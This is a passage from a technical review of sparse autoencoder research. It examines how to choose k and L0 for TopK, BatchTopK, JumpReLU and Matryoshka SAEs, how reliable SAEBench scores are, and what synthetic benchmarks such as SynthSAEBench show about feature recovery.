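Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that SAEBench scores vary substantially between training runs, though they don't quantify the variation. They point to the published results for SCR, TPP and sparse probing on Gemma 2 2B, which are too noisy to support fine distinctions between designs. Averaging over many seeds would help, but it often takes too much compute for SAEs trained on language models.

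Ghosh and colleagues tested BatchTopK with 16,384 latents and k = 80, and found sparse probing accuracies of 0.732, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.765 as the training data grew from 5 to 500 million tokens. More data is unlikely to help, then hurt, then help again, so much of this 0.058 range is probably chance. The Matryoshka SAE's lead at 500 million tokens was smaller than that range, at 0.041. On SCR, the Matryoshka SAE led by 0.105, while the BatchTopK scores varied by only 0.014. Its advantage on SCR is therefore much more convincing than its advantage on sparse probing.

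Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole curves. Many scores depend strongly on L0, so this also avoids the common mistake of crediting a new design for an improvement that came only from a more favourable L0.

### Do the same latents come back?

An SAE can score almost the same as another and still contain different latents. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction. They then counted how often both pairings chose the same partner, and how often the pair's cosine similarity was also above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

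| SAE | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

After training on 5 million tokens, BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 80 already had a loss recovered of 0.979, close to the reference value of 0.987. But only about one BatchTopK latent in 45 met the strict standard by then. Good scores after a short run are therefore weak evidence that a longer run would find the same latents.

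Agreement between the pairings is a weak standard, because both can match latents with different meanings. In one example from a ReLU SAE, both pairings matched a latent for medical topics such as cancer with a latent for mathematical expressions and code, although their average similarity was only between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

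The ReLU SAEs were more reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. But the two kinds of SAE in the table aren't matched on L0, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from the activation function.

It also doesn't show how many latents two full-length runs would share, because Ghosh and colleagues compared runs with different amounts of data, not repeated runs with the same amount. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights. If they shared their starting weights, these percentages probably overstate the agreement between independent runs.

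The training description also leaves some doubt about the cause. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation vector once and kept the number of training steps fixed, but with a fixed batch size of 2,048, both can't be true when the amount of data varies. The runs with less data may also have had fewer updates, and either difference could explain their different latents.

They give a theoretical reason why more data may not be enough. They prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents as the amount of data grows, but only under several conditions. Training has to reach an optimal solution, and all optimal solutions have to contain the same latents. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for BatchTopK on a language model.

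### Estimating k from the data

Instead of comparing many values of k, a researcher could let another kind of SAE determine how many latents it needs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, did this in April 2026 with sparsemax, a function that turns a list of scores into weights that sum to 1. It subtracts one threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero. The threshold τ is the value that makes the remaining weights sum to 1:

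$$z_i = \max(s_i - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \sum_i z_i = 1$$

For scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so two latents are active. If one score is far above the rest, only that latent is active. The number of active latents therefore varies between inputs, with no k or sparsity penalty.

Wang and colleagues trained such an SAE, with 49,152 latents, on ImageNet activations from the image model CLIP. On average, 24 latents were active per sample. They then retrained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 24 instead of their earlier 32. To compare the two values, they had CLIP classify food photographs from the Food101 dataset, using reconstructions from only the latents most often active for each class. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

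| Latents kept per class | TopK, k = 32 | TopK, k = 24 | BatchTopK, k = 32 | BatchTopK, k = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.64 | 0.99 | 6.46 | 7.36 |
| 5 | 21.74 | 24.42 | 37.86 | 44.53 |
| 10 | 30.21 | 42.88 | 48.99 | 49.52 |
| 50 | 57.89 | 66.80 | 68.37 | 69.40 |
| All 49,152 | 54.96 | 47.67 | 75.44 | 75.60 |

BatchTopK improved in all five rows, though most of the gains were around one percentage point or less. TopK improved in three rows and got worse in two, including the one that uses every latent. The test covers one dataset and two values of k. A value of 16 or 20 might have done better still, so the table doesn't establish that 24 is the best choice.

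The figure of 24 is also not a reliable count of the concepts in an image, because the number of active latents under sparsemax depends on the scale of the scores. If the three scores in the example double to 2.4, 1.2 and 0.2, the threshold becomes 1.4 and only one latent stays active, although the scores have the same proportions. Training sets this scale to reduce the reconstruction error, so the number of active latents may not reflect the true number of features. The estimate is also specific to CLIP and ImageNet. For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the similarity between decoder directions to choose k, and they arrived at an L0 near 200.

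### What the scores can show without known features

A benchmark can show that one SAE does a particular task better than another on a particular model, if the difference is larger than the variation between runs. But benchmark results can be a poor guide to whether the latents match the model's own features, as a control experiment by Karvonen and colleagues shows. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on a copy of the model with random, untrained weights.

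The trained model scored only slightly higher than the random one on automated interpretability, and lower on TPP. It scored better on sparse probing and SCR.

A random network's activations still contain information about the input words. Classifiers given its whole activation vector recognised the test concepts 84% of the time, compared with 94% for the trained network. An SAE trained on the random network can therefore have latents that respond to particular words and are easy to describe. Karvonen and colleagues caution that they designed the tests to compare SAEs on the same network, and that TPP in particular is misleading across networks because the classifiers start from different accuracies. But the interpretability result still means that a latent can have a good description without corresponding to anything the model learned.

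The tests with labelled concepts are weak in a different way, because they cover very little of what a language model represents. SAEBench's sparse probing uses 35 tasks from five datasets, and its absorption test covers only the first letters of words. An SAE with 65,000 latents could do well on all of these tests and still have poor latents for most other concepts.

A low score is also hard to diagnose. If no single latent recognises a profession well, the SAE may have no latent for it or may have spread it over several. A more specific latent may have absorbed part of it, or the model may not represent it as a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that researchers can't find out why an SAE scores poorly without access to the true features. The best-scoring k is hard to interpret for the same reason. If probing works best at an L0 of 80, that may be because about 80 features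 are active on a typical token, or because the tested concepts happen to match single latents at that setting.

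## Synthetic data with known features

Researchers can train an SAE on artificial activation vectors built from feature directions they chose, then check directly which features it recovered.

### Building activations from known directions

The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of feature directions $f_i$, each of length one.
2. For each sample, draw at random which features are present and how strong each one is.
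3. Multiply the direction of each present feature by its strength $m_i$ and add up the results:

$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i$$

4. Train an SAE on millions of these vectors, then compare its latents with the original directions.

The average number of features present in a sample is the true L0.

We can compare latents with features by measuring the cosine similarity between decoder directions and feature directions, or by checking whether each latent is active on the samples that contain its feature. The two methods can disagree because the encoder and the selection rule, not the decoder direction, determine when a latent is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* warns that a latent can have the right decoder direction and still almost never be selected for its feature, because other latents usually rank higher.

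### Setting k too low or too high

In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, $f_0$, tended to occur with each of the other four, which were unrelated to one another. A BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 learned all five directions.

They then trained a second SAE with k = 1.8, starting it at the correct dictionary so that a bad starting point couldn't explain a bad result. Training still moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each picked up some of $f_0$, but none of one another's features. When $f_0$ instead tended to be absent whenever another feature was present, the four latents picked up a negative amount of it.

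Negative mixing could be common in language models because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Strengthening this latent to steer the model towards French poetry would also push the model away from Harry Potter, and the result may not correspond to any meaningful state of the model.

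The mixing grew as k fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. The mixing also grew with the strength of the correlation. With no correlation there was no mixing, even at k = 1.8.

A larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. (The paper's feature frequencies, which fall evenly from 0.345 to 0.05, add up to 9.9, so one of these figures may be a misprint.) At k = 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. At k = 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At k = 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

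When k is too small, reconstruction error does not reveal that an SAE has learned the wrong latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions, let it use five latents per sample on average, and tested it on 100,000 samples. Its MSE was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better on a plot of error against L0, the standard way to compare SAEs. If k = 32 is too small for GPT-2 small, BatchTopK's lower error at that setting could partly come from exploiting correlations between features better than TopK does.

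They also changed k during training, moving it steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and keeping it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at k = 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at k = 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. Some researchers already start with a large k and lower it to prevent dead latents, and this result is a second reason to do so.

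### Why a missing latent tilts the others

A calculation with two features explains the direction of the mixing. Suppose both features have strength 1 when present, and k is so small that $f_1$ has a latent but $f_0$ does not. If $f_0$ is present on 40% of tokens, the SAE's bias can still add the average amount of $f_0$, 0.4, to every reconstruction.

Now suppose that $f_0$ is present on 70% of the tokens that contain $f_1$. On those tokens, the bias leaves 0.6 of $f_0$ missing 70% of the time, and supplies 0.4 too much the other 30%. If the latent points exactly along $f_1$, the expected squared error is

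$$0.7 \times 0.6^2 + 0.3 \times 0.4^2 = 0.30$$

Let the latent's direction tilt by an angle θ from $f_1$ towards $f_0$, and let its activation be the input's component along the tilted direction, after subtracting the bias. The expected error becomes

$$\sin^2\theta - 2(0.3)\sin\theta\cos\theta + 0.30\cos^2\theta$$

The 0.3 in the middle term is the average amount of $f_0$ on these tokens that the bias does not account for, 0.7 − 0.4. The error is lowest, at 0.19, when the tilt is about 20 degrees. At this tilt the latent reconstructs $f_1$ less accurately, but the total error falls because the latent also reconstructs some of the $f_0$ that usually occurs with $f_1$.

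Without correlation, $f_0$ is present on 40% of the tokens with $f_1$, the same as on other tokens. The average left over is then zero, so the middle term disappears and the error is lowest with no tilt. If $f_0$ is present on only 10% of the tokens with $f_1$, the average is −0.3 and the best direction tilts about 18 degrees away from $f_0$. All three cases match the results from the five-feature model.

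Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this pressure. In the first, an SAE can use only one latent at a time to represent two perpendicular features. If the features ever occur together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. The second, mentioned earlier, is that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum if k is too small. It holds for any number of features, as long as some inputs contain more than k of them.

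Neither theorem requires correlation, which seems to contradict the experiment in which uncorrelated features did not mix. The results probably differ because the theorems assume an SAE with no biases (and with an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder). Without a bias, the SAE has no constant term to supply the average amount of $f_0$, so tilting the latent can reduce the error even when the features are uncorrelated. In the uncorrelated example, a tilt of 27 degrees would reduce the error from 0.40 to 0.20.

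The missing bias also matters for the negative mixing. In the proof of the second theorem, strengths are always positive, so tilting the latent towards the missing feature lowers the error whatever the correlation. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't support the remark after it, which suggests that the latent tilts away from a feature that rarely occurs with the latent's own feature. The calculation with a bias does give this negative mixing.

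Given the second theorem, a TopK SAE might need a k close to the largest number of features in a sample, whereas BatchTopK needs only the average. If the five features were independent, about 32% of samples would contain three or more. With k = 2, BatchTopK can give those samples extra latents and use fewer on others, but TopK can't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They expect their results to hold for TopK because it is so similar to BatchTopK, but this difference is a reason for doubt.

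### Looking for the right k in the decoder

When several latents pick up the same missing feature, they become more alike. Two latents for perpendicular features that both tilt 20 degrees towards $f_0$ have a cosine similarity of about 0.12 instead of zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose the average similarity between decoder directions as a sign of mixing:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

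Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent i, and the sum covers every pair of the n latents. The absolute value counts negative mixing as well. The measure doesn't require labels or knowledge of the true features, but it requires SAEs trained at several values of k.

In the 50-feature model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, over five seeds. The minimum was still close to the true L0 when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions and so overlapped. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum moved down to 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features active in a sample. The right k therefore depends on the width of the SAE as well as on the data, and a narrower SAE may need a lower k. Even at 7.6, the narrow SAEs mixed features somewhat, because 25 latents can't represent 50 features separately.

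Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the measure on language models by training BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They used 500 million tokens and three seeds for each value of k. In both models, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks performed best near the same L0.

If 200 is about right, most published SAEs are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100. The original BatchTopK experiments used a k of 16 to 64. Karvonen and colleagues suggested a range of 50 to 150 as a compromise between eight tests, several of which give their best scores at a lower L0 than probing does here.

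Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider $c_{dec}$ more reliable for ruling out a k that is much too low than for finding the best one. The curve has a clear minimum on Llama, but on layer 5 of Gemma it has a long, nearly flat stretch above the elbow, with the lowest point somewhere inside it. The measure also doesn't fully agree with sparse probing, especially at high L0. They recommend using it alongside tests such as sparse probing, and see the strongest case for it in areas such as biology, where there may be no labelled concepts to test an SAE on.

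They also tried to adjust k automatically during training by following the slope of $c_{dec}$. This worked very well on synthetic data but took a lot of tuning on language models. The slope is shallow near the right k, and $c_{dec}$ responds to a change only after many steps, so the method can easily lower k too far, and the latents may not recover.

### JumpReLU at high L0

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU outperforms BatchTopK in sparse probing at high L0, and there is a similar difference in $c_{dec}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Above those L0 values, $c_{dec}$ rose much less for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK.

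Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds are responsible. Their evidence comes from projecting training activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs. A latent that mixes many features should have larger projections, both positive and negative, on arbitrary inputs. At L0 values of 10 and 2,000, the projections were widely spread around zero, and at 200 they were much closer to it. At an L0 of 750, most were closer still, but a second group of projections had values above 10. They take this to mean that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU's thresholds also varied more between latents as L0 rose, as expected under their explanation.

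However, the encoder bias can also give BatchTopK latents different cut-offs. Suppose the shared threshold is 2 and a latent has a bias of −1. The latent is active only when its score before the bias is above 3, so 3 is its effective cut-off. A score of 3.5 gives an activation of 2.5, whereas a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 3 and no bias would give 3.5. Moving a BatchTopK latent's cut-off therefore also changes its activation for a given score. The BatchTopK SAEs relied on their encoder biases much more heavily than the JumpReLU SAEs did.

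The two methods also differ in how they train. The version of JumpReLU in this experiment sends gradients through the threshold to the other weights, so training can adjust the threshold and weights together. BatchTopK's threshold gets no gradient. A JumpReLU SAE with one trainable threshold for all latents would show which difference matters, but the comparison didn't include one.

JumpReLU also had the advantage in the 50-feature model that its L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. Indirect control of L0, which researchers usually count as a weakness of penalties, helped here because training on this data moved L0 towards the right value, whereas a BatchTopK SAE would have kept whatever k it was given.

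### SynthSAEBench

Models with 5 or 50 features are far simpler than a language model. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. They added several properties that they expect real features to have:

- **Unequal frequencies.** A few features are very common and most are rare, much like words in a language.
- **Hierarchy.** Two-thirds of the features form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent never occur together.
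- **Correlation.** Features also have weak random correlations outside the trees.
- **Overlap.** The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Training it on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU, so researchers can repeat the training with many seeds.

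Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five kinds of SAE on the benchmark, at L0 values from 15 to 45. For the two kinds that use a penalty, L1 and JumpReLU, a controller adjusted the penalty coefficient during training until L0 reached the target. They measured how closely decoder directions matched the features, and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of a latent's activations where its feature is present, and recall is the fraction of the feature's occurrences where the latent is active.

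BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well, with nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. This is consistent with JumpReLU's lead on Gemma, which appeared only at high L0 and with a different training procedure. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best on both measures but reconstructed poorly. They did worse at low L0, apparently because many of their latents were dead.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the best reconstruction of the five but matched the features poorly. Like the earlier classical methods, they choose one latent per round and correct for overlaps between rounds. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well. Their more flexible encoder seems to have used combinations of latents that fit the overlaps.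 So the crude ranking in TopK and BatchTopK may do less harm than the earlier crosstalk examples suggest, at least when the SAE also has to learn its dictionary.

No SAE recovered the features fully. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, and the best F1 score was about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the activations with the correct labels averaged an F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A logistic regression and an encoder row with its own threshold both compare a weighted sum to a cut-off, so the SAE's encoder could have detected the features much better than it learned to.

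### A conflict over TopK and BatchTopK

SynthSAEBench's original comparison did not include TopK, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested it on synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 present in an average sample, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

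When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200. When a few features were common and most were rare, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in that setting.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench. Recovery in the table is an average of the highest cosine similarities between true and learned directions.

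| SAE | Variance explained, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Variance explained, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They attribute TopK's lead to its stricter limit, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. That may be part of the reason, but by the argument about samples with more than k features, BatchTopK should have done better, because the number of features varied from sample to sample in both datasets. BatchTopK's reconstruction error was also slightly lower than TopK's on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, but here it is far higher.

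The high error suggests that BatchTopK's training got stuck, since mixing features to reconstruct better should have lowered the error. Matryoshka SAEs came last in this table, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found them best at recovery on the same benchmark. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Korznikov and colleagues reused their settings from the data with 3,200 features. Until someone tunes each method separately, these results are better evidence that BatchTopK can fail badly than that TopK generally finds more features.

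Korznikov and colleagues themselves call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified setting. They base this on a control experiment with Gemma 2 2B, in which they fixed parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained this way scored nearly as well on standard tests as their fully trained counterparts. But their main conclusion is that these tests can't show whether an SAE has found real features. If so, the tests also can't show that TopK's advantage in finding real features disappears on a language model.

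### Using synthetic data to check the benchmarks

The case for an L0 near 200 depends on sparse probing being a reliable indicator of correct latents. Chanin (2026) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* with 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, using synthetic versions of the SAEBench tests. In these probing tasks, a probe detects whether a certain feature, or a combination of two or three features, is present.

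Sparse probing scores correlated reasonably well with how closely decoder directions matched the true features. For tasks involving features the SAE could be expected to cover, the rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the kind of task and the number of latents in the probe. Chanin also found that the version of the test with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure on language models. The comparison with $c_{dec}$ used this benchmark, so the audit supports that comparison.

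It also suggests that 200 may be too high. A probe learns its own cut-off, so it does not penalise a latent that is active too often. In the audit, the match between directions stayed high at high L0, but for most kinds of SAE the F1 score fell once L0 passed an optimum. A researcher who wants to read off which concepts are present on a token may therefore need a smaller k than is best for probing.

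An SAE can also score well on sparse probing just because it has many latents. Korznikov and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 random, fixed decoder directions reached an accuracy of 0.69 with a single latent, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained SAE. The encoder of the fixed-decoder SAE was still trained, so its latents weren't random detectors. Even so, a peak in probing accuracy is weak evidence that the decoder directions are correct.

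The audit found more serious problems with two other SAEBench tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR. With ten latents set to zero, TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 latents, as if training made the SAE worse. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead on SCR and the better TPP results at L0 values above 400 are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. The direct measurements on SynthSAEBench are better evidence for the Matryoshka design.

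### Features that are linear by construction

One objection to all these experiments is that their data is built to fit the assumptions behind SAEs. Every synthetic feature is a single direction, and every activation is a sum of such directions. But language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, differently.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this makes SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on data perfectly matching its assumptions is unlikely to succeed on a real model. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces several results from language models, including the strong probing scores and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs.

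The reply justifies taking failures on the benchmark seriously, but an SAE that succeeds on it may still fail elsewhere. Even failures carry over only if the synthetic data are at least as easy as real activations, and they may not be. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap, so some of the benchmark's settings could make the data harder than real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess these settings. They still conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are linear. The experiments do show a problem with the SAEs, but if a language model has nonlinear features, the linearity assumption could be a problem too.

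*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and synthetic tests that SAEs generally can't recover all features unless the features are extremely sparse. The 50-feature model seems to be an exception, since BatchTopK learned all its features even though an average sample contains 22% of them. But those features are perpendicular, so the encoder had no crosstalk to remove. Choosing the right k was enough in that case, but may not be when features overlap.

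Nonlinear features could also mislead $c_{dec}$. An SAE might cover a curved set of activations, such as a circle, with many latents that point in slightly different directions. Their similarity would raise $c_{dec}$ even though none mixes unrelated concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such groups by measuring each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour. The similarities were higher than for random directions, but few were extreme. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. These near-copies would barely change an average over the 537 million pairs in an SAE with 32,768 latents. But in the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very similar neighbours, so $c_{dec}$ may be less reliable for image models.

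The benchmark is fast and gives a clear score, which also makes it convenient for automated research. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post from the benchmark's developers, describes how Anthropic's model Claude worked autonomously to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Claude found a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010, turned it into an encoder and combined it with the Matryoshka design, which raised performance by a few percentage points. The developers had not yet tested how well the changes work on language models, and they advise against adopting all of them until that testing is done.
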